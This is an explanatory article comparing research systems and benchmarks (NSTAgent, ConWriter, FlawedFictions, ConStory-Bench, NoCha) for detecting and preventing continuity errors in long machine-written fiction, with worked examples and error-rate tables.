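| 4 | **Replaced:** Nora knows that her father drowned himself and has told nobody. | **Added:** Thomas's letter of 14 June asks about flood damage to the boathouse. Nora burns the letter. | **Removed:** reveal how the father died. **Added:** Nora must tell Edwin the truth. |
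| 9 | **Replaced:** Nora is at home, worn out by the flood. | **Added:** the river floods the boathouse in August 1921. | No change. |

The event from chapter 9 is now a line or two below the letter that mentions it too early. The list also stays short enough to read. In novels of about 100,000 words written with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the final state held on average 12 characters, 158 past events and 9 open requirements, or about 180 entries in place of 6,700 sentences.

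In chapter 20, the model can look up Edwin's entry and see that he does not know about the suicide, instead of rereading the fifteen chapters since the letter. This works as long as the model updated his entry correctly after each of those chapters.

Nora's age is less likely to be recorded. NSTAgent's instructions for describing a character do not mention age, and they limit past events to those that may affect the plot and do not already appear in the outline. A birthday could easily be left out. The model can recover such details by searching or rereading earlier chapters.

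Wan and Chen tested the state and the tools for rereading, searching and correcting by removing one at a time from the system, using stories of about 20,000 words. They used a language model to count contradictions, and the count per 10,000 words was 8.4 with the complete system, 9.4 without the state, and 9.8 without the tools. Removing the state mostly led to timeline errors and forgotten plot threads. Removing the tools mostly led to errors in timelines and factual details, which fits the example of Nora's age, because a short record preserves the plot better than it preserves exact wording.

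A plain summary of the story so far did worse than either, at 10.9. The model rewrites the summary after every chapter, and each time it may drop a seemingly minor detail or change a fact without anyone noticing. More elaborate records require more computation. DOME, an earlier system that stores entities and their relations in a graph, needed about 3,500 language-model calls for a 10,000-word story, whereas NSTAgent needed 68. NSTAgent's cost grows roughly in proportion to length, reaching $1.32 for a 100,000-word novel.

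Wan and Chen name several related systems. FactTrack tracks facts about the story's world and when they hold, while SCORE and CHIRON keep records of characters and events. Storing times with facts would help a program check what Edwin knew in a given chapter. NSTAgent replaces his entry whenever it changes, so by chapter 30 the current entry shows that he knows the secret but not when he learned it. To recheck chapter 20, a program would need the state saved at that point.

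### Setting rules for each scene

A record shows what has happened, but it does not define what would count as a mistake in the next scene. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, a different group from the one behind ConStory-Checker, have a language model set out three lists before it writes each scene: conditions that must already hold, changes that the scene must bring about, and changes that it must not make. For Edwin's visit in chapter 20, the lists might be:

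- **Must hold beforehand:** Edwin does not know how Nora's father died.
- **Must change:** Nora comes to trust Edwin.
- **Must not change:** Edwin does not learn about the suicide.

ConWriter then adds up the draft's violations:

*V* = *V*(before) + *V*(required) + *V*(forbidden) + *V*(other)

The last term covers broader faults, such as slips in the timeline or style. The program accepts the scene only if *V* is zero. If Edwin consoles Nora about the suicide, the program rewrites the offending sentences, perhaps so that he only says he is sorry for her loss, and checks the scene again. If no version passes within a fixed number of attempts, it rejects the scene and leaves the record unchanged.

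ConWriter also separates facts that should stay fixed, such as the rules of the world and the characters' attributes, from facts that change during the story. Nora's date of birth would be one of the fixed facts, so ConWriter would be less likely than NSTAgent to lose it.

To decide where to check most closely, ConWriter estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence. Some evidence supports this approach. In two Qwen models, Li and colleagues found that uncertainty about the next word was 12 and 19 percent higher in passages with contradictions than in the stories overall. When a model's word probabilities are unavailable, ConWriter uses the variety of the vocabulary and the density of punctuation instead. A nervous character who talks in fragments might well raise that score even if the passage contains no contradiction. The program therefore uses uncertainty only to direct its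 checking and repairs, never as proof of an error.

ConWriter's formulas resemble those of epistemic logic, but an epistemic program derives what Edwin can know from the events, while ConWriter checks only the items on its lists. If the model doesn't list a rule against Edwin learning the secret, ConWriter doesn't check for it. With either method, a person or program must still read Edwin's words and decide whether they show that he knows the secret.

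The published tests of *ConWriter* are small, with twenty stories for each model and length. At a target of 3,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 1.07 reported errors per 10,000 words unaided and 0.13 with ConWriter, or roughly ten errors across all twenty stories unaided and one with ConWriter. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano had no reported errors with or without ConWriter, so its stories of this length could not show whether the method helped.

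### Checking during the writing or afterwards

NSTAgent and ConWriter check a story while a model is writing it, when a mistake is easiest to fix. If Edwin reveals in chapter 20 that he knows the secret, the model can change the line before ten more chapters build on it. NSTAgent also starts from a complete outline, which would include any plan to reveal that chapter 20 was a dream. A checker that reads a finished manuscript has no outline, but it can use the ending to detect that chapter 20 was a dream or that a prophecy never came true.

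NSTAgent lets the model correct up to three passages per chapter, but across a 100,000-word novel, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made only about two corrections and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made almost none. Wan and Chen conclude that the benefit comes mainly from having the record at hand while writing. NSTAgent is therefore better evidence about preventing contradictions than about finding them in a book someone else wrote.

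The same model writes the chapters and the record. Suppose it misrecords the date of Thomas's letter as 14 August. A flood in early August then agrees with the record, so nothing prompts the model to check chapter 4, where the date is still June. A separate checker that returns to the text could catch this error. A careful publisher would therefore want both kinds of check, and would want the later one to build its own record from the manuscript instead of using the writer's.

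The writer's record is still worth giving to the checker, but only for finding forgotten plot threads. NSTAgent keeps a list of future requirements for the story, and its 100,000-word novels ended with about nine still open. An editor could check each one to see whether the story left it unmet or the model failed to cross it off.

### What the author or editor still decides

A tool like ConStory-Checker gives an editor two quotations, their locations, a type of error and an explanation. This resembles a copy editor's query to an author, and the recipient still has the same decisions to make. In one report that Li and colleagues print, a box is labeled "Donations - 1983" in a grandmother's handwriting, and a character later says that the grandmother donated the contents "when I was in middle school". Whether these conflict depends on the speaker's age, which neither quotation gives, so the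 editor has to go back to the story to find out.

If the contradiction is real and the author did not intend it, someone has to decide which passage to change and what else the change will affect. Moving the flood to May would fix Thomas's letter but disrupt everything else in chapter 9 that depends on the month being August.

A manuscript may still contain errors when the checker reports none. If the 55 percent recall from the planted-error test carried over to a real novel, the checker would miss nine errors for every eleven it found. An editor who relied on it and read less carefully could leave more errors in the manuscript than they would have without it.

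There is little evidence about how well authors and editors work with such tools. According to Ahuja and colleagues, Mirowski and others interviewed people who had co-written screenplays with language models in 2023, and the participants complained of inconsistent plots and characters. Their complaints suggest that a checker could be useful, but the study did not test one. Wan and Chen's research involved no human participants. Li and colleagues recruited professional writers, but had them compete with the checker instead of using it. A more useful trial would give the checker's reports to half of a group of copy editors, compare the errors left in each half's manuscripts and the hours spent, and count the reports the editors dismissed.

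## How well do language models find plot holes planted in short stories?

Researchers can measure a checker's recall on stories where they planted the errors. Ahuja and colleagues took stories written by people and had a model contradict one fact in each, whereas Li and colleagues had a model write flawed stories from scratch.

Ahuja and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Chadalapaka and others, who in 2023 made synthetic examples of plot holes by negating a random statement from a story. This often fails to make a plot hole. For example, if the statement is about the color of a hat that never comes up again, its negation contradicts nothing. As far as Ahuja and colleagues know, nobody checked those examples by hand.

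### Planting an error

One story in the benchmark is an Irish tale told by a traveler named Michael Hart. Some girls take him home, feed him and go out, and he "did not see them again". Two men then carry in a corpse and order him to turn it on a spit over the fire.

Ahuja and colleagues plant an error in a story like this with a program called FlawedFictionsMaker, which relies on two OpenAI models. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes about the characters and setting. It also scores how much the later acts depend on each fact. The program keeps only the moderately important facts, because negating a trivial one would change nothing later on and negating a central one would make the story nonsensical. In Hart's tale, the chosen fact is that the girls leave for good.

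GPT-4-turbo then rewrites the whole story as though that fact were false, so that the girls stay in the house. Finally, the program joins the original first act to the second and third acts of the rewritten version. In the resulting story, Hart never sees the girls after supper, but when the men bring in the corpse, the girls notice his fear and stay close by.

The program discards any story with more than five changes, because the model could make a mistake in each one. It then shows GPT-4o the altered lines and asks five times whether they contradict the rest of the story, which it keeps only if at least four answers are yes. Human annotators make the final decision. Ahuja and colleagues screened out candidates who might use a chatbot by giving them a test on which ChatGPT got half the examples wrong.

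This filtering makes the benchmark's labels more trustworthy, but it also favors errors that GPT-4o can recognize once someone points to them. Every planted error contradicts something in the first act, so none is a contradiction between two later passages. The benchmark's recall figures may therefore be too high for the subtler errors that authors make by accident.

### Scores on stories of about 700 words

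The benchmark, FlawedFictions, contains 207 flawed stories and 207 untouched originals, averaging 731 words. They include fairy tales, myths, legends and historical fiction from Project Gutenberg. Accuracy measures how often a model correctly says whether a story contains an error. For the localization score, the model must also correctly identify at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction. A correct answer of "no error" gets full credit on both measures, so always answering "no error" scores 0.50 on both.

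For the human comparison, nine undergraduate English majors judged 50 of the stories. Each story received three responses, and the students could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The table also includes results for FlawedFictionsLong, a set of 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words.

| Checker | Accuracy, short | Precision, short | Recall, short | Localization, short | Accuracy, long | Localization, long |
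|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Entailment model | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
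| Always "no error" | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 | – | – |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students' accuracy and came within a point of their localization score. The students gave only about 150 answers in all, so their true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower. The entailment model, which compares sentences two at a time, flagged something in every flawed story but almost never the planted error.

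The totals are similar, but the mistakes differ. Claude flagged 83 percent of the flawed stories, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 31 percent of the clean ones. The students flagged 64 percent of the flawed stories and about 12 percent of the clean ones. OpenAI's o1 flagged fewer stories than either, including about 2 percent of the clean ones and fewer than half of the flawed ones.

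Claude pointed to the right sentences in 64 percent of the flawed stories. In nearly another fifth, it correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong place. Claude may have found a second, real error in some of those stories, but a yes-or-no test would have counted all of them as correct.

False alarms would matter more in practice, because half of the benchmark's stories are flawed and a publisher's share may be lower. If only 10 of 100 stories contained an error, then at the rates above Claude would flag 8 of those 10 along with 28 clean stories. The students would flag 6 flawed stories and 11 clean ones, and o1 would flag 4 flawed stories and about 2 clean ones. Which checker is best depends on how much work it takes to dismiss a false report and how much harm a missed error does.

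### People overlook details, and models misread them

Ahuja and colleagues examined the mistakes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made. The models often mistook a bluff or a show of kindness for a contradiction in someone's character. They miscounted the characters still alive and misjudged how much time had passed. In fairy tales, they sometimes reported magic as a logical error. When a character vowed not to try any suit more than once and then tried several, Claude reported a broken promise, although trying each suit once is consistent with the vow.

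The students rarely made such mistakes. They mostly overlooked details, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. For example, a reader who has forgotten by the third act that the girls left for good will not notice the contradiction when they appear in the room.

These weaknesses are another reason to have a model flag possible errors and a person judge them. Ahuja and colleagues tested a version of this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles. One copy reported errors, and a second copy, the verifier, judged each report. If the verifier rejected a report, the first copy tried again, up to five attempts. Precision rose from 0.73 to 0.81, but recall fell from 0.83 to 0.63 because the verifier rejected many real errors along with the false ones. The localization score barely changed.

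People may be better at checking a model's reports, since annotators rejected most of the errors that Claude reported in the original stories. But that test included no reports of planted errors, so it does not measure how many real errors people would wrongly reject.

### Longer stories and longer reasoning

On FlawedFictionsLong, nearly every model did little better than chance. The best, o1, had a localization score of 0.53, against 0.51 for always answering "no error". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.35, worse than if it had never reported an error. It still flagged 77 percent of the flawed stories, but it now also flagged roughly 64 percent of the clean ones. Longer stories may cause more false alarms because they contain more pairs of passages that look contradictory out of context.

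The two sets differ in more than length. All the longer stories are fairy tales, and the paper's lead author checked about two-thirds of the planted errors alone. But scores tended to fall with length within the shorter set too. The correlation was weak, though statistically significant for 13 of the 14 models tested. The students did not read the longer stories, so it is unclear whether their scores would have fallen less than the models' did. The upper limit for these stories, 4,000 words, is only about the length of a chapter in a novel.

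Letting models reason for longer before answering made little difference on the short stories. o1's accuracy fell from 0.71 at its lowest effort setting to 0.69 at its highest. When OpenAI's smaller o3-mini went from under 1,000 tokens of reasoning to over 5,000, its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but its localization score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. On the longer stories, the highest setting cut o3-mini's localization score from 0.46 to 0.07, because it reported errors almost everywhere.

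Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, as extended thinking raised its accuracy from 0.66 to 0.73 and its localization score from 0.55 to 0.66. It still scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated about a tenth as many tokens.

Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settle on a mistaken suspicion and keep building on it. Checking every suspicion would be impractical in a long story because it has so many pairs of sentences to consider. The researchers did not determine whether the models lacked suitable training or whether extra reasoning is the wrong approach.

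### Can training fix it?

In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on FlawedFictions. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct yes-or-no answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy on stories not used in training rose from 57 to 89 percent. A variant that also penalized long answers reached 94 percent while producing only six tokens per story, too few to compare passages in writing.

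A small model scored 18 points higher than the English students, but it may have learned to recognize machine-written prose rather than plot holes, since all of the flawed stories in the benchmark, and none of the clean ones, contain text written by a model. In Hart's tale, the narrator is "stiff and fatigued" from the slowness of the canal, while in the planted sentences the girls follow him outside with "their faces filled with concern". A reader could guess which story had been altered without noticing any contradiction.

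Ahuja and colleagues had considered a related shortcut, that models might recognize famous stories in their original form. They therefore made two alternative sets in which the supposedly clean stories are machine-edited too. In one, the clean stories are complete rewrites, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as before, which suggests that the models had not been relying on style. In the other, GPT-4o made the clean stories by adding to each flawed story an explanation meant to resolve its error, and nobody checked the results by hand. Both models did much worse on this set, perhaps because they ignored the explanations or because the explanations failed to resolve the errors.

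Models that weren't trained on the benchmark had little chance to learn its quirks, so their results don't rule out that a trained model used a shortcut. Gurung and colleagues tested their trained model only on the yes-or-no question, with about 62 stories. A newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 60 percent with their training method, which is some evidence against an easy shortcut. Testing the trained 7-billion-parameter model on the alternative sets and asking it to locate the errors would show more clearly what it had learned.

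### Machine-written summaries and retellings

Ahuja and colleagues also used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier, to look for contradictions that models introduce when they rewrite stories. Several models summarized 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retold the 207 original stories from FlawedFictions in modern settings. The detector flagged at least 45 percent of each model's summaries, compared with 31 percent of the full tales. It flagged 27 to 53 percent of the retellings, depending on the model, compared with 14 percent of the originals.

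Those rates include false alarms and leave out errors the detector missed. On FlawedFictions, it missed 37 percent of the flawed stories, and its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 15 percent of the clean ones. That false-alarm rate would account for all the flags on the original versions of the retold stories. If both rates carried over to the retellings, a model with 27 percent of its stories flagged would have contradictions in about 25 percent of them, because false alarms would slightly outnumber misses. A model with 53 percent flagged would have contradictions in about 80 percent.

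The rates may well not carry over, because Claude sometimes mistakes fantasy for inconsistency, and a fairy tale moved to a modern city gives it more chances to do this. The comparison doesn't establish how many contradictions models add when they rewrite stories, but it is reasonable evidence that they add some, especially since Ahuja and colleagues found clear cases by reading the stories.

### Newer tests

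The models that Ahuja and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published FlawedFictions results for the leading models of 2026, but two later studies of short stories provide partial evidence.

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, gave six open models 25 pairs of stories that were almost identical, except that one version contained a contradiction. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger, although the flawed version has established that she is a vegetarian. The models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Four of the six gave the sound and flawed versions average ratings less than a point apart, and Qwen2.5-7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61.

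The models' internal activity was a much better guide to which version was flawed. A simple classifier trained on that activity identified the flawed version with 80 to 96 percent accuracy right after the contradictory sentence, but with only 60 to 82 percent accuracy by the end of the story. This method required knowing where the contradiction was, and de Langis and colleagues caution that the classifier may have detected surprise instead of contradiction. Still, the results suggest that asking a model for one coherence rating at the end of a story is a poor way to find a contradiction, even if the model's internal activity reflected it earlier.

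The models' internal activity also responded more strongly to clashes with a setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than to clashes with a character's traits, such as Mary's cheeseburger. Human reading times showed no such difference. A model can recognize the jeans as odd from general knowledge of restaurants, but it has to remember from the story that Mary is a vegetarian.

*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect the kind of error Edwin makes in *The Ferry House*, when he acts on a secret that nobody has told him. The benchmark has 500 sound stories and 500 in which a character uses knowledge they could not plausibly have. The stories average 601 words. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 classified 68 percent correctly, and the other models managed roughly 60 percent or less. People with no training on the task got 76 percent.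 The students on FlawedFictions also got 76 percent, but the two tests use different stories and errors, so comparing models' scores on them cannot show whether models have improved.

A second task used passages averaging 93 words. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, who finds an injured person out of Mark's sight. The model has to choose whether Mark will look for the dog or call for help. Across the task, people chose correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Guessing would give 50 percent. Forgetting earlier chapters cannot explain mistakes in passages this short. The models seem to have answered as if Mark knew what the reader knows. A checker that makes the same mistake would not flag the scene in which Edwin consoles Nora.

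Rerunning FlawedFictions on current models would take little compute, since the set is only about 300,000 words. But it has been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its stories and answers. A fairer test would use FlawedFictionsMaker to plant errors in new stories and have a model rewrite the clean ones too, so that the models being tested could not identify the flawed stories by their style.

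## What changes when the text is as long as a novel?

The longest stories in the FlawedFictions tests averaged 2,703 words, and most models did little better than guessing on them. A single chapter of a 100,000-word version of *The Ferry House* would be longer. A longer novel gives the writer more earlier statements to contradict. Doubling the number of statements roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so if every pair had the same small chance of contradiction, a novel twice as long would have about four times as many contradictions. The checker also has more to read and report, and may miss a larger share of them. A low count for a long novel can therefore mean either that the novel is consistent or that the checker missed many contradictions.

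### Errors per 10,000 words

The largest set of measurements comes from ConStory-Bench, for which Li and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. One prompt asks for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a bull moose on a late delivery. ConStory-Checker then uses OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions in each story.

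The score is the consistency error density, the number of reported errors per 10,000 words:

density = *e* ÷ (*w* / 10,000)

Here *e* is the number of errors reported in a story and *w* is its length in words. If a checker found all four slips in *The Ferry House*, the novel's density would be 0.4. A model's score is the average density over its stories.

| Model | Density | Errors per story | Average words |
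|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 0.15 | 3,724 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 0.53 | 13,393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 0.20 | 1,624 |

GPT-5 had the lowest error density of the systems tested, and LongAlign-13B had the highest. GPT-5 and GPT-4o tied on a plain count, both averaging 0.09 errors per story. But GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long, far shorter than the prompts asked for, and its error density was six times as high.

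Dividing errors by length also distorts scores, because a single error in an 800-word story gives it a density of 12.5 errors per 10,000 words. About nine in ten of LongAlign-13B's stories were under 1,000 words. Dividing its total errors by its total words gives about 1.2 errors per 10,000 words, a third of its official score.

Error density also gives no credit for length when a story has no errors, since the score is always zero. Li and colleagues therefore also rank the stories written for each prompt by *w* ÷ (1 + *e*), where *w* is the word count and *e* is the number of errors. An error-free story scores 8,000 if it has 8,000 words and 800 if it has 800. But this measure rewards padding, since a 16,000-word story with one contradiction also scores 8,000.

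Most of the reported errors were in the timeline and plot or in factual details such as names, quantities and appearance. Errors of narrative and style were rare for most models, but ConStory-Checker is also worst at finding these. Stories with factual errors tended to have errors of characterization too (a correlation of 0.30), while errors of style were almost unrelated to the other kinds.

Li and colleagues also recorded where the conflicting passages were for seven of the nineteen subtypes. Confusions of narrative perspective came early and close together. In the other subtypes, the first passage was on average 20 to 24 percent of the way through the story and the second 34 to 49 percent. If the two passages fell at random points, the averages would be 33 and 67 percent. Perhaps models establish most of their facts early and contradict them soon afterwards. But o4-mini, which reported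 the errors, may also read the second half of a story less thoroughly, and the positions alone cannot rule that out.

### When the judge reads a whole novel

Dividing the number of reported errors by a story's length is fair only if errors grow in proportion to length. Li and colleagues found that this was roughly true for stories of the length they studied. Wan and Chen tested whether it holds for novels by having a judge read complete stories of up to 100,000 words, which an early version of NSTAgent had written from 20 prompts. For each story, they counted how many error subtypes appeared and how many contradictions the judge reported.

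| Story length in words | Subtypes per story | Subtype density | Contradictions per story | Contradiction density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.1 | 1.47 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The subtype density fell by about 40 percent at each step. Wan and Chen conclude that this happened because the judge could not list every contradiction in so long a text, not because the program wrote more consistently at greater length. If the stories were equally consistent at every length, the judge found about half as large a share of the contradictions at 100,000 words as at 20,000. If the longer stories were less consistent, the share was even smaller.

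Part of the fall comes from the counting rule. The benchmark's official code counts distinct subtypes of contradiction, and *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), a paper on memory for story-writing programs, describes the same rule. Since there are only nineteen subtypes, a 10,000-word story can have a density of up to 19 per 10,000 words, but a 100,000-word novel cannot exceed 1.9, however many contradictions it contains. The number of contradictions has no such limit, so the fall in its density, by 26 and then 31 percent, is a better guide to how much the judge was missing.

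### Checking the last 10,000 words

Wan and Chen address this by having the judge read the whole novel but report errors only from about the last 10,000 words. They insert a marker where this section begins, which in a 100,000-word novel is before the last four of forty chapters. The judge reports a contradiction between two passages only if the later one comes after the marker, though the earlier one can be anywhere in the book. Wan and Chen then divide the number of errors by the number of words after the marker. The judge therefore has a similar amount of text to report on whatever the novel's length, and it still checks that text against everything that came before.

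Measured this way, the density of contradictions no longer fell as stories grew. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote from a running summary of the earlier chapters, the judge reported 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories of 10,000 words, 10.9 at 20,000, and 11.8 at 100,000. With NSTAgent's structured record, the figures were 6.4, 8.4 and 7.2. The increase with the running summary would fit the idea that contradictions are harder to avoid when there is more earlier text, although most of the increase came by 20,000 words.

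One of the novels written from summaries shows how a continuity error can develop. Its plot depends on a videotape that affects only people born after 1990, so the characters keep stating their birth dates. Dr. Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. A later summary gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and by chapter 38 her birth date is 6 February 1963.

The method makes an exception for abandoned plotlines and counts them across the whole novel, because a judge cannot tell from the last chapters alone which threads the author dropped. It still divides the count by the 10,000 words of the window, which gives abandoned plotlines more weight in longer books. For NSTAgent with GPT-5.6 Luna, they made up 15 percent of the reported contradictions at 10,000 words and 26 percent at 100,000.

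A fixed window is useful for comparing writing programs, but it can't replace copy editing. In *The Ferry House*, it would cover roughly chapters 28 to 30. All four slips become apparent by chapter 20, so even a perfect judge would report none of them. The ending may also be unrepresentative because it has the most earlier text to contradict. An editor could instead move the window through the book in ten steps. If the judge reread everything up to the end of each window separately for each of the five error categories, it would read 2.75 million words to check one novel.

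### Can the judge remember the beginning?

Even when the judge only has to report problems within a window of text, it may have to look much further back to find them. Wan and Chen tested this by inserting 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories written by NSTAgent. The second statement was always inside the window, and the first was up to 101,000 words earlier. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120. A weaker judge they had tried earlier found 93 percent of contradictions in the shorter stories but only 53 percent in those of 50,000 words or more.

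These contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, such as Nora's age being stated in chapter 1 and a different age in chapter 30. Novels also establish many facts less directly. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could follow such facts. They paid people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. Their benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books averaging 98,587 words. Nearly all the books were published in 2023 or 2024, so that models were unlikely to have been trained on them.

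One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns a character in *The Tainted Cup* who tries to work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She fails in the true claim and succeeds in the false one. A reader who has understood that the key is really the cure for a poison will see why she fails.

A model reads the whole book, judges one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing gives 25 percent. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8 percent, and every open-weight model scored below chance. Readers who checked 152 single claims agreed with the labels on 97.4 percent of them. GPT-4o labeled about 77 percent of single claims correctly, which is the fair figure to compare with the readers' result.

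Karpinska and colleagues asked readers how much of the book each of 121 pairs depended on. The six commercial models together got 59.8 percent right when one or two sentences were enough to judge the pair, but 41.6 percent when the pair required reasoning over the whole book. They also did better on historical fiction (56.4 percent) than on speculative fiction (38.8 percent). A model can use information about the nineteenth century from its training data, but it has to get the rules of an invented world from the novel. The speculative novels were also longer on average, but length does not fully explain the results, because the models did better on the historical novels than on the contemporary ones, which were shorter.

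The clearest evidence that length itself lowers accuracy comes from a test on four short story collections. Models answered the same questions twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the entire collection, which was about six times as long. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy dropped by as much as 44.5 percentage points with the entire collection, while Google's Gemini models stayed fairly accurate.

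A correct label did not guarantee that the model had understood the book. Three of the researchers read the explanations that accompanied correct labels and found mistakes in 17 percent of Claude 3 Opus's and 22 percent of GPT-4o's. In one explanation, GPT-4o quoted a sentence about a man seizing a woman by the neck, but that sentence does not appear in the novel. An editor who received the quotation as evidence of a contradiction would waste time looking for it.

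These results are for models from 2024. Wizwand's *SOTA Long narrative understanding QA benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists a later result of 65.1 percent for MiA-RAG. This appears to be the method in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), which looks up relevant excerpts for the model. The score may not be comparable with GPT-4o's, because Karpinska and colleagues keep the full benchmark private and share only a sample about classic novels, which models have probably seen in training. The score also does not show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

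NoCha is also easier than continuity checking in one respect, because the model receives the claim it has to verify. A model asked whether Edwin could have known about the suicide by chapter 20 only has to find the answer, while a checker reading the novel unprompted has to think of the question first.

### Why two papers report such different densities

Like Li and colleagues, Wan and Chen measured stories of around 10,000 words that a model had written in one go, and they used the same nineteen subtypes. Yet the better models in ConStory-Bench have densities below 1, while Wan and Chen report 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Counting every contradiction instead of every subtype raises those figures to 9.3 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Luna's subtype density is 48 times that of GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, but its stories are unlikely to be that much less consistent.

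The counting rule cannot explain this, since the figures of 6.2 and 5.4 follow the same rule as ConStory-Bench. The prompts explain little of it. Wan and Chen used only prompts that supply just a premise. In ConStory-Bench, such prompts gave most models their highest densities, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the density was 0.67 instead of 0.52. Wan and Chen also rejected stories that were more than 20 percent too long or too short, so no story they accepted was only a quarter of the requested length.

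Wan and Chen replaced the judge, o4-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and told it to look for errors after a marker, which they put before the first chapter in 10,000-word stories. In a trial on 20 stories, they compared this with a version that kept the same instructions but left the marker out of the text. Adding the marker nearly tripled the number of errors the judge reported, and the share of reports that were correct barely changed.

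The closest thing to a direct comparison involves DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote stories both for Wan and Chen and for the tests of *ConWriter*, the program that sets rules for each scene. In the *ConWriter* tests, which used o4-mini as the judge and the official procedure, its unaided stories had a density of 1.07. The density was about six times as high for Wan and Chen, who used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the new instructions. The judge may not account for the entire difference, because the *ConWriter* stories were much shorter, with a target of 3,000 words. The *ConWriter* group warns that a story much shorter than requested can look more consistent than it is.

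We can separate the influences by writing the reported density as

density = (*r* × *k* × *E* + *A*) ÷ (*w* / 10,000)

where *E* is the number of real errors in the story, *r* is the checker's recall, *k* is how many times it lists each error it finds, and *A* is the number of false alarms. Suppose a 10,000-word story contains four real errors. A checker that finds half of them, lists each once and raises no false alarms reports a density of 2. Another that finds all four, lists each twice and raises one false alarm reports 9. The density belongs to the story and the checker together, and a figure quoted without its checker means very little.

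DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high *k* and a fair number of false alarms. In the test with inserted statements, it filed a single contradiction under about four subtypes on average. It also reported 6 of 24 harmless pairs as contradictions of the kind it was asked to find. Wan and Chen consider the subtype count the more cautious measure, but it also counts an error filed under four subtypes four times. o4-mini missed 45 percent of the planted errors. The true densities may well lie between the two sets of figures.

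Comparisons between models scored by the same checker are safer, because much of its bias affects all of them, but they can still be wrong if the checker favors certain models. Wan and Chen note that their judge belongs to the same family as one of the two models it scored, and o4-mini and the top-ranked GPT-5 both come from OpenAI. Densities also vary widely from story to story. For NSTAgent's 10,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average was 6.4 and the standard deviation 3.3, so one manuscript's score is weak evidence about the program that wrote it.

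### Estimating the errors nobody found

With a real novel, nobody knows *E*. But two checkers working separately can provide an estimate of it, using a method that ecologists call capture-recapture and use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one checker finds 20 real errors in a manuscript and another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second checker found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that its recall is about 50 percent. If so, its 15 errors are half of all the errors in the book, and the total is 30:

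*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ÷ *m* = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of errors that each checker found, and *m* is the number that both found. Together the checkers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain in the manuscript.

This estimate works only if the second checker is no more likely to find an error the first checker found than one the first checker missed. Similar checkers don't meet this condition, because both notice the easy errors and overlook the hard ones. Suppose the novel has 30 easy errors, such as wrong ages, and 20 hard ones, such as Edwin knowing something too early, which neither checker can detect. The checkers could still find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common. The estimate would still be 30 errors, but the true total would be 50, leaving the author with 25 undiscovered errors instead of 5.

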